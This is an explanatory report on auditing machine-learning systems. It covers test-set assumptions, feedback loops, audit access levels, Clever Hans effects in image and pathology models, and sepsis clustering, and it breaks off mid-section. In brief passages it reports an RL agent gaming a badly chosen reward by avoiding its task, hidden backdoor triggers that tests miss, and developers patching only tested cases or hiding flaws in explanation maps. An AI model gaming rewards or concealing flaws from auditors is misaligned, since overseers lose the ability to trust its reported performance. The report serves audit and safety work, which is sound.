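# Risk and Audit of Reinforcement Learning, Unsupervised and Generative Systems

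## How supervised models are tested, and which assumptions fail for other systems

In machine learning, engineers fit a program, called a model, to data instead of writing its rules by hand. A model may hold millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it will do its job, so people judge it mostly by running it and counting its errors. This works well for models that predict a known kind of answer, such as the postcode on an envelope, and the statistics behind it are old and simple. Other systems have no known answers to compare with, change the situations they later meet, or earn a good score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Someone who audits such a system (examines it against stated criteria) can often still produce a score, but the score may be much less informative.

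### Four kinds of learning

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a video site to show how supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning differ. The example extends fairly easily to generative models.

In supervised learning, engineers train a model on examples that come with the correct answer, called the label. For example, a video site that records who watched which video and for how long can train a model to predict watching time from a video's length, content and popularity. Once a viewer closes the video, the site can compare the prediction with the actual watching time.

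Unsupervised learning has no labels. The model finds structure in the data, for instance by sorting everything one person has watched into groups, which may turn out to follow topic or mood. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the framework has no performance measure for judging one grouping better than another.

A generative model produces new text, images or other data resembling what it was trained on. The site might train one on the descriptions of older clips, then use it to write a description for each new clip.

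Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error. An agent, here the part of the app that picks the next video, makes a choice, records how long the viewer stays, and adjusts its future choices to increase viewing time, without being told which video was the right one to show.

RL has a small vocabulary of its own. At each step $t$ there is a *state* $s_t$, a description of the situation; in the video app this is roughly what the viewer has watched and skipped so far. The agent takes an *action* $a_t$ (it plays a particular video) and receives a *reward* $r_t$, a single number such as the minutes watched. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns a state into an action, or more exactly into a probability for each possible action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts it to raise the *discounted return*, which Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues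 (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the last step that counts, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor greater than 0 and at most 1. A small $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for little.

The discount factor $\gamma$ can determine which policy scores higher. Suppose policy A gets a viewer to watch for 5 minutes, then 4, then 1, while policy B gets 3, then 0, then 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, B scores higher, 11.1 to 9.4, but with $\gamma = 0.5$, A scores higher, 7.25 to 5.5. The planning horizon also affects which behaviour is learned. Gilbert and colleagues describe a self-driving car that plans too short a distance ahead and learns to brake hard just before a stop sign, and one that plans too far ahead and drives well under the speed limit to save fuel.

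Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which also assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, without any earlier history. Whether this holds for a bored viewer depends on what the designer included in the state.

Gilbert and colleagues note in the *Reward Reports* paper that supervised learning is the special case of reinforcement learning in which the horizon is one step and the reward is accuracy. The model makes one prediction, somebody compares it with one answer, and the next prediction starts afresh. The standard test relies heavily on this separation between predictions.

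### Why a held-out test set works

A model can get every training example right by memorising it and still fail on new cases. So engineers hold some labelled cases out of training, run the finished model on them and count the errors. Testing on held-out sets and public benchmarks is the dominant way of evaluating AI systems before release, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026).

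The quantity that the count estimates has an exact definition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give the *risk* of a model with parameters $\theta$ as

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the cases come from, $z$ is one case with its label, and $\ell$ is the loss, which we can set to 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The risk is then the error rate over everything $\mathcal{D}$ could produce. We can't observe this rate directly, but we can estimate it from a random sample from $\mathcal{D}$.

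If a model makes 200 errors on 10,000 independent labelled cases, its estimated error rate is 2%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 / 10{,}000}$, or 0.14 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%. If many people repeated the test with new samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The calculation doesn't require any knowledge of how the model works internally.

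The margin of 0.27 percentage points assumes that the 10,000 cases are independent. Suppose they are instead frames from only 100 videos, and the model gets each video's frames either all right or all wrong. The test then has effectively 100 observations, and the margin grows tenfold, to 2.7 percentage points. An estimate of 2% would be compatible with a true rate of 4%.

Even with a proper sample, the interval describes future performance only under four conditions:

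1. Correct answers exist. Without a label there is nothing to call an error.
2. The model stays fixed. The 2% belongs to the version that took the test.
3. Cases in use resemble the test cases, which in the notation above means that both come from the same $\mathcal{D}$.
4. Errors can be counted one at a time. Each case is right or wrong by itself, and a mistake on one does not alter the next.

A program that reads postcodes on envelopes comes close to meeting all of these assumptions. Each envelope has a true postcode, the software changes only when the post office installs a new version, handwriting changes slowly, and misreading one envelope does not make the next one harder to read. Cheating can break these assumptions even in a case like this. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where software in the cars recognised the official test and cut emissions only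 during it, so cases in use did not resemble the test cases at all.

### What the other kinds of learning break

| Kind of learning | Correct answers exist | Model stays fixed | Use resembles the test | Errors can be counted singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without retraining | Yes | Yes | For a time | Usually |
| Unsupervised | No | Until somebody refits it | For a time | Rarely |
| Generative | Many acceptable answers | Until the next update | Users bring new requests | Not in long conversations |
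| Reinforcement | Only a reward | Not if training continues in use | The policy shapes its own cases | Rarely |

An auditor can measure how similar the videos in each group are, or check whether a second sample produces the same groups. Both checks are useful, but stable, compact groups could still be based on mood when the site needed groups based on topic, and counting errors would not reveal this. An auditor also cannot always judge each video's placement separately, because an unchanged video can move to a different group when engineers refit the groups with a few hundred new videos.

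Generative models have a milder version of the missing-label problem. A prompt such as "Describe this clip" has thousands of good answers, so comparing the output with one stored reference answer is a poor test, and someone has to judge its quality instead. Some tasks, such as sums, still have a checkable answer. In a chat, a single reply may be the wrong thing to score. *Reward Reports*, by Gilbert and colleagues, argues that particular responses cannot be meaningfully isolated from long exchanges, which may influence a user well after they end. The model may also change without the user noticing. OpenAI has put a succession of retrained models behind the same ChatGPT text box, so last year's test may not describe the current model.

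All four conditions are harder to meet in RL. A high return shows that the agent collected reward, which is only a proxy for what the designers wanted. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a maze. If the reward is badly chosen, the agent may avoid the task altogether to keep its time down and still score well.

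Errors also accumulate when a system makes a sequence of decisions. Suppose a policy makes a bad choice 2% of the time, independently at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of a run with no bad choice is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. Some bad choices will be harmless and one may be ruinous, but the 2% rate counts them equally. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a bad choice can lead to a state that training barely covered, where another bad choice is more likely.

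### Shift from outside, and shift that the system causes

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data that engineers trained or tested a system on and the data it receives in use. Much of it has causes outside the system, such as a new camera that takes sharper pictures or a recession that makes borrowers poorer. An auditor can respond by drawing a new sample, labelling the cases and recomputing the error rate.

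A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's outputs alter the data it is later trained or run on. The Center for Human-Compatible AI explains three forms with a thermostat. In control feedback, the thermostat turns on the furnace, which changes the next temperature reading. In behavioural feedback, a "smart" thermostat also retunes itself from its stored history. In exogenous feedback, the people in the house start to dress differently and the electricity bill changes. The mathematics of RL covers control and behavioural feedback, but the reward function normally omits exogenous effects.

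Supervised models can cause shift too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of this, replacing the fixed $\mathcal{D}$ with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of cases that results from deploying the model with parameters $\theta$. In a standard example, also used in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a lender charges more for loans to people whom the model marks as likely to default, and the higher price makes them more likely to default.

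Consider a hypothetical group of borrowers who would default on 10% of ordinary loans and 20% of expensive ones. The model predicts a 20% default rate, so the bank offers them only expensive loans, and 20% default. An auditor who draws a new random test set from the bank's customers will find the forecast accurate. The evidence against the forecast would have come from ordinary loans to the same people, which the bank never made.

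Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best available on the data that its own deployment produces, and they liken such points to echo chambers. A stable model need not be the one with the lowest risk after deployment. Checking for stability is fairly easy, since current data suffice. Finding the best model is much harder, because current data generally do not show how any other model would have fared. They also split the risk of a new model $\theta$, which is about to replace the current model $\phi$, into two parts:

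$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

The term before the brackets is the error under current conditions, which an ordinary test measures. The bracketed term is the change in error that comes from shifting the data, which the paper calls *steering*. The equation is a tautology, as the paper acknowledges, but unlike a single accuracy figure, it shows that a video site can lower its error either by predicting its viewers better or by making them more predictable.

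The usual response to any data shift is to retrain on recent data, which is sensible when the shift has an outside cause. If the model causes the shift, the retrained model will cause a new one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how this cycle can continue with a suboptimal model always in use. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the model's effect on the data is weak enough and the loss function is suitably curved and smooth.

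A toy traffic forecast shows what "weakly enough" means. An app publishes a forecast $\hat{y}$ of how full a road will be, and drivers react so that the road is actually $0.8 - 0.5\hat{y}$ full. The app then publishes each observed result as its next forecast. A first forecast of 0.8 drives people away and yields 0.4, and the following rounds yield 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, approaching 0.53, a forecast that comes true after publication. If drivers react twice as strongly, so that the road is $1 - \hat{y}$ full, a forecast of 0.8 yields 0.2 and a forecast of 0.2 yields 0.8. The app alternates between these two forecasts forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would have been right.

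An auditor can tell the two sources of shift apart most cleanly if the model does not act on some people, for example a random sample of applicants who all get the ordinary loan. These applicants live through the same recession as everyone else, so a lasting difference between them and the applicants the model does act on is the model's effect. The bank has to agree to this in advance, and it costs money if the forecasts were right.

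*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour that nobody specified and that appears through training, scale or interaction between systems. In Los Gatos, California, for example, drivers following routing software have clogged suburban roads. Gilbert and colleagues explain in *Reward Reports* that the shortcut works badly when many drivers take it. Each recommendation could still pass a test by itself, because the shortcut may well be faster for one car.

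### Where the division blurs

The lender's model is an ordinary supervised model, but retraining it on the results of its own decisions creates a feedback loop. Predictive policing is a more serious example. If a department sends more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, the patrols make more arrests there, and those arrests become the labels for the next round of training. Gilbert and colleagues cite research finding that such systems can amplify racial bias in arrests. A held-out set of arrest records would have the same bias as the training set.

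A chatbot combines several kinds of learning. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a task much like supervised learning except that the text supplies its own labels. They then commonly fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and next apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of replies provide the reward. Gilbert and colleagues describe the result in RL terms: the conversation so far is the state, a reply is an action, the user's next message supplies the dynamics, and a thumbs-up can serve as reward. Classifying a chatbot only as "generative" can make it easy to overlook that its makers also trained it to win approval. The categories are still useful (aviation regulators write their own definitions of the learning types), but how a system gets its data and updates is a better guide to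 what can go wrong with it.

### Audits, assurance and safety cases

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an *audit* as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper proposes using outside auditors at the companies with the most advanced systems. Developers also audit themselves, with better access but an obvious conflict of interest.

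An audit needs criteria, and people who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about which criteria to use. Vadlamani and colleagues revisit a well-known example, COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants. The developer, using a different definition of fairness, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

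*Assurance* is the wider work of producing evidence to justify confidence that a system meets its requirements. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness, and counts over 524 companies in the British market for it. It reports that the quality of their services is unclear, that technical standards are still developing, and that assurance firms say they cannot get the information they need.

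A *safety case*, one product of assurance, is a structured argument with supporting evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) quotes the definition in the ministry's standard, which requires the argument to show that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice back six decades, mainly through nuclear, defence and automotive work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the most advanced AI systems fit the basic definition of safety-critical in some deployments, so it is reasonable to use safety cases for them too. The "given environment" requirement is hard to meet for AI. A 2% error rate can serve as evidence, but the safety case also needs an argument that the conditions under which it was measured will hold where the system is used, and an explanation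 of what happens when they stop holding.

### What an auditor gets to see

An auditor with access only to a system's outputs, usually called black-box access, can send it inputs and study the responses. This is enough to run a held-out test and to try to provoke bad behaviour, by hand or with an automated search. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the legal or practical minimum for any audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system.

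Earlier the same year, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs for such evidence to support a general understanding. A typical test set can easily miss backdoors, for example, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. A developer who has information about the test can also patch the behaviour on the tested cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Outputs are good evidence about the inputs that were tested, so the disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. It concerns how much those outputs show about other inputs.

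White-box access gives auditors the model's internals: its weights, the activations it computes on the way to an answer, and the gradients, which show how a small change in the weights or input would change the result. An automated search for inputs that make the model fail can work without gradients, but it is more efficient and reliable with them, according to Casper and colleagues. Auditors can also fine-tune the model to see whether it still has abilities that safety training suppressed. Partial access, for instance to the probabilities behind each output, is called grey-box access.

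Casper and colleagues classify access to training data and logs separately, as "outside-the-box" access, together with access to source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Much of the information needed to audit the systems in this report comes from these sources. The weights alone will seldom be enough to establish whether test questions leaked into the training data, when the developer last changed the model, or which decisions produced the records it now trains on. Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, living documents that would record some of this information as a system changes.

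Definitions of white-box access differ. Brundage and colleagues include training data, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that white-box access typically excludes it. When a company announces a white-box audit, readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether the auditor saw the training data.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much an outsider can rely on them. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months with black-box access to one system and largely takes the company's statements at face value, at a loosely estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. It adds some access to internals, interviews with staff, and a check that the audited model is the one the public is using. The third level involves years of continuous white-box monitoring, and the fourth requires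 verification strong enough to catch a company intent on deception. In January 2026, they judged that neither of the top two levels was feasible yet.

Even an in-depth audit can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when a key assumption fails. For a test set, this would mean publishing the 2% figure with the model version, the source and date of the cases, and the kind of use they represent, then withdrawing it when the developer releases an untested update.

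## Image models and anomaly detectors that rely on irrelevant features

A held-out test checks whether answers are correct, so it can easily miss a model that gets them right for a bad reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's expression and posture, as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts. Counting the correct answers at Hans's public shows would not have revealed this, because the handler's cues were present there too.

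When a supervised model relies on irrelevant features, the cause is usually a coincidence in the labelled data, such as a watermark that appears mainly on pictures of one class. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for the same problem in models trained without task labels. They studied representation models, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, and anomaly detectors, which score how unusual an image is. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

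### How a model learns which images are similar

If $\Phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that a representation model produces for image $x$, the similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists:

$$k(x, x') = \Phi(x)^\top \Phi(x')$$

That is, we multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results.

The training images aren't labelled to show which belong together, so developers train the model on a substitute task. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring it, then adjusts $\Phi$ until copies of the same image get similar numbers and copies of different images do not. Barlow Twins works in much the same way but uses a different safeguard against giving every image the same numbers. CLIP learns from images and accompanying text collected from the internet, and is trained to give each image numbers similar to those of its own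 text.

Training makes a model rely more on any feature that helps with the substitute task. Lettering in a picture often helps CLIP match the picture with its text, so CLIP becomes sensitive to lettering. In a photograph of an angler holding a fish, the angler tends to be in the middle and remain after cropping, so SimCLR can match the two copies from the angler alone. This is not an error by the standard of either model's training, but a program that later uses SimCLR's features to tell fish apart may get poor information about the fish.

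### Chest X-rays

The medical test used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. Kauffmann and colleagues simulated the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when there were few images of the disease. They combined two sets of X-rays. The first had 2,597 older images from a single hospital, all COVID-negative, published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The second had 535 images from a mixed collection on GitHub, 342 of them positive. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on PubMedCLIP's representation.

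The classifier's accuracy on the test set, averaged over the positive and negative classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it labeled 40% of the GitHub negatives as positive. There were only 25 of these negatives, so the 95% interval for the false positive rate is about 21% to 59%. Even a rate of 21% would be a serious problem in a clinic, where images are likely to be as varied as the GitHub ones.

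An auditor who knew where each image came from could have found this by splitting the test results by source. Without that information, the auditor would have seen only a respectable overall score. Checking whether the groups were stable would not have helped either, since annotations can produce very stable groups.

### Tracing a similarity back to the pixels

The audit method that Kauffmann and colleagues used is called BiLRP. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output among the pixels that produced it. It works as follows:

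1. Run both images through the model and record the activations at each layer.
2. Take one entry of the first image's representation and divide it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. Repeat this layer by layer down to the pixels.
3. Do the same for the matching entry of the second image. Multiply each pixel's share in the first image by each pixel's share in the second, which gives a score for every pair of pixels.
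4. Add these scores over all entries of the representation, group the pixels into patches, and draw lines between the patches with high scores.

In the paper's notation, where $\otimes$ means multiplying every share on the left by every share on the right, this is

$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

Each neuron passes all the relevance it receives to the layer below, a property that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) compares to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits.

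Suppose a model detects only two things in an X-ray, a printed mark and a lung shadow. The first entry of its representation is twice the mark plus the shadow, and the second entry is the shadow alone. X-ray A has a mark of strength 3 and a shadow of strength 1, so its representation is (7, 1). X-ray B has a mark of strength 2 and a shadow of strength 2, so its representation is (6, 2). Their similarity is 7 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 44.

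To trace this back, we split A's 7 into 6 from the mark and 1 from the shadow, and B's 6 into 4 and 2. The second entries come entirely from the shadows. Multiplying the shares and adding them up gives:

| | B's mark | B's shadow |
|---|---|---|
| A's mark | 24 | 12 |
| A's shadow | 4 | 4 |

The four numbers add up to 44, and only 4 of that comes from comparing one lung shadow with the other. A healthy patient's X-ray with a mark of 3 and no shadow has the representation (6, 0) and a similarity to A of 42. A sick patient's X-ray with a shadow of 2 and no mark has the representation (2, 2) and a similarity to A of only 16. A classifier built on these similarities would tend to put the healthy patient with A.

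In the real X-rays, BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive images to written annotations that both contained. The classifier also used annotations, mostly in the upper right corner, as evidence against COVID. Since 2,552 of the 2,720 negative training images came from the NIH, it had mainly learned what an NIH negative looks like. Negatives from GitHub had different annotations, and the classifier often labeled them positive.

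### Trucks and fish

Changing an image gives better evidence of a cause than a line drawn between two annotations. Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers on several general image models to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They added a printed logo, similar to one on pictures of garbage trucks, to all 400 truck test images. For the fish, they selected the pictures that contained people and reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person no longer indicated the species. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

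| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised model | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is convincing because only the logo changed. CLIP fell from first place to second, behind the supervised model and barely ahead of Barlow Twins. In 55.1% of its errors, CLIP called another kind of truck a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

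The fish result is harder to interpret. On pictures without people, SimCLR scored 78.4%, about the same as on pictures with them, and the supervised model fell to 81.9%. Some of the drop probably comes from how the classes are weighted, since scores on both groups of pictures were lower than on the full set. But the errors fit the explanation. In more than 70% of their mistakes, SimCLR and Barlow Twins classified the fish as one of the six species most often photographed with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised model.

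The study concludes that these flaws come less from the data than from the way the models learn. CLIP and SimCLR behave differently on the same pictures, which supports this to some extent. But CLIP also had different training data, so the comparison does not separate the two causes cleanly.

### Anomaly detectors

A factory has many pictures of good products and few of defective ones, so engineers often train a detector on good products only and flag anything that differs too much from them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) tested three such detectors. A kernel density estimator scores an image by its distance from the training images. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the image, then scores it by how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. A deep one-class model measures distance in the features of a trained neural network.

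They used altered handwritten digits and MVTec, a collection of photographs of 15 products and materials in which people had outlined each defect. This allowed them to compare the pixels behind an anomaly score with the actual defect. Their measure was

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{detection accuracy} - \text{explanation accuracy}$$

Detection accuracy here is the chance that a random defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a random good one. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the map of relevant pixels and the outlined defect. It is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap.

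On toothbrushes, the deep model had a detection accuracy of 96.4% but an explanation accuracy of only 20.4%, so its Clever Hans score, the difference between the two, was 76.0. The autoencoder's worst case was bottles, with 95.0% detection accuracy and 25.9% explanation accuracy. In one picture, a large contamination covered the centre of a bottle, but the autoencoder's score came from fine details near the rim. Every detector relied on the wrong features in at least some cases, each in a different way. The kernel density estimator in effect measures how far an image is from the average training image, so ordinary wood stripes can contribute more to its score than small holes in the wood.

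The Clever Hans score can also be high for a sound detector. If a map spreads all its relevance evenly over 4 pixels of a 100-pixel defect, the cosine similarity is 0.2, although every relevant pixel belongs to the defect. So the maps are worth inspecting too, as the researchers did. They also averaged the three detectors' scores. The combination detected fewer defects than the deep model alone but relied less on the wrong features. They judged it the best overall, though that ranking depends on how much weight one gives to detecting defects and how much to avoiding the wrong features.

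The 2024 study then tested what happens when the irrelevant feature disappears. Its main detector, D2Neighbors, adds up the squared pixel differences between a new image and the closest training images. The researchers traced each anomaly score first to those training images, then to pixels, and finally to coarse and fine detail. Part of the score came from very fine detail unrelated to any defect, such as specks on a pill or individual toothbrush bristles.

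They then replaced the crude method of shrinking the photographs with a better one that smooths away noise, and the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. Cleaner images can lead to more missed defects because noise also raises an item's score. Suppose noise adds 6 to every score, a defect adds 5, and the factory flags anything above 9. A defective item scores 11 and gets flagged. If better image processing cuts the noise's contribution to 3, the same item scores 8 and passes.

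PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also got worse. Its average F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and its score on toothbrushes fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Blurring all images before training brought D2Neighbors back to 0.93 and PatchCore up to 0.96. These averages cover only five of the 15 MVTec categories, chosen because D2Neighbors did well on them at first, so blurring may work less well on other products.

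### One representation, many later models

The X-ray classifier can be written as a weighted sum of similarities to its training images:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, k(x, x_i) + \theta$$

Training the classifier sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the threshold $\theta$, but the similarity $k$ comes from the representation model. If $k$ depends mostly on annotations, a classifier for pneumonia or broken ribs built on the same representation may well have the same weakness. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, traces PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to the original CLIP and calls such shared models a "single point of failure".

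Repairing the shared model once is attractive because otherwise every team that uses it has to find and fix the same flaw. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early CLIP layer that responded most strongly to text. Removing 5 raised accuracy on trucks with the logo from 80.5% to 85.0% without reducing accuracy on the original pictures. With 20 removed, both accuracies fell to 81.2%. Whoever repairs the model therefore has to choose how many to remove, and a setting that suits trucks could hurt a program that needs to read street signs.

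### Testing for the hospital of origin

Pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, has many shared models of this kind. Developers train them on large numbers of tissue images, and others build diagnostic tools on top of them. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a visible signature in the images unrelated to the patient's disease.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 small images covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each image they found the 50 most similar ones and calculated a robustness index:

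$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model to score above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's representation identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. When a nearest-neighbour classifier got the cancer type wrong, the closest misleading images came from the patient's own centre in over 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

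*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 centres, and found weaknesses in every model. Its benchmark, PathoROB, uses a revised index on which 1 would be full robustness. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). BIFOLD describes an example in which a model confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. Correcting the stain colours and the representations reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

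Being able to recover the hospital does not prove that a diagnosis depends on it. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 models on a tumour-detection dataset. From every model, they could identify the hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy, but they could also distinguish tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy. Even with a general image model included for comparison, they could identify the hospital 91% of the time. They therefore measured which signal was stronger by checking, for each image, whether the same kind of tissue from another hospital was closer to it than the other kind of tissue from the same hospital.

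Tissue outweighed hospital for the typical image in 13 of the 20 models. But hospital outweighed tissue for some images in every model, from 9.2% of images for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% for Hibou-L. Grisi and colleagues also found that, for every model, fewer than half of the images in this dataset counted towards the revised robustness index, because the nearest neighbours of the rest usually shared both tissue and hospital. An average score can therefore leave out many of the cases an auditor would want to see.

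Larger models may not solve the problem. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology models under eleven realistic image changes and found that mid-sized models were about as robust as larger ones, or more so. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, reports encouraging robustness in several models, particularly when the training data for the diagnostic task included a few slides with different stains. However, the study varied only stains and scanners, and hospitals differ in other ways too.

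Developers are also beginning to treat PathoROB as a target. Aignostics, whose researchers helped create it, uses it to promote the company's own model, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to evaluate attempts to repair ten models. A buyer would benefit from asking for results from hospitals outside the benchmark, including the one where the model will be used.

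### Limits of explanation-based audits

LRP and BiLRP require white-box access. An auditor who can only run the model can still test it by adding a logo or changing the resizing method, but has to suspect the feature first. Anders and colleagues point out that tests for chosen features cannot discover unexpected ones, and that reading thousands of explanation maps one by one depends heavily on the examiner's attention and knowledge.

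The maps can be misleading. Anders and colleagues cite research showing that someone can alter a model so that its maps become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same. This matters most if the developer has a reason to hide a flaw. Even when the developer is honest, the choice of LRP propagation rules and settings can change the map. It is safest to treat a map as a hypothesis and test it by changing the feature it highlights.

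Deciding whether a feature is irrelevant takes expert judgement. An annotation on an X-ray might record that the patient was too ill to stand, which is evidence about their health, but a diagnostic tool that relies on it may fail at a hospital that doesn't write such notes. People in fish photographs are a distraction when naming the species but useful for finding pictures of anglers. A shared model has to serve both tasks, so its developer can't decide for every user which features are irrelevant.

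Removing one irrelevant feature may leave others in place. CLIP responds to faces as well as text. Kauffmann and colleagues report no repair for the fish task. After any repair, an auditor needs to trace the similarities again and repeat the tests on new images, because the model may now rely on a feature nobody has thought to check.

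## Patient subtypes in sepsis found by clustering

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Uncovering heterogeneity in sepsis* (van Amstel, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) reports about 49 million cases and more than 11 million deaths a year, and says that no specific treatment has proved successful. One possible reason is that sepsis is several illnesses, so a drug trial averages the results of patients the drug helps with those of patients it harms. Researchers have looked for these subtypes with *clustering*, a form of unsupervised learning that groups similar cases. Because no patient's true subtype is known in advance, an auditor cannot check the groups by counting misclassified patients.

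### The four subtypes

The best-known scheme comes from Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*. They used electronic records of 20,189 visits to 12 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2010 and 2012, all by adults who met the criteria for sepsis within six hours of arrival. For each visit they took 29 variables, such as age, blood pressure and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), and kept the most abnormal value of each from those six hours. They filled in missing values with statistical estimates. They then clustered the visits into four groups, named with Greek letters.

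| Subtype | Share of visits | Typical features | Deaths within 28 days, 2010–2012 | Deaths within 28 days, 2013–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 33% | Fewest abnormal results | 5% | 9% |
| β | 27% | Older, more chronic illness, kidney trouble | 13% | 11% |
| γ | 27% | More inflammation, lung trouble | 24% | 9% |
| δ | 13% | Shock, liver trouble | 40% | 29% |

### How clustering divides patients

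Seymour and colleagues used a version of *k-means*, where $k$ is the number of groups. Basic k-means works as follows:

1. Choose $k$ and place that many starting centres among the patients.
2. Put each patient in the group with the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its patients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.

The procedure looks for groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$, with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, that make this sum small:

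$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x_i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

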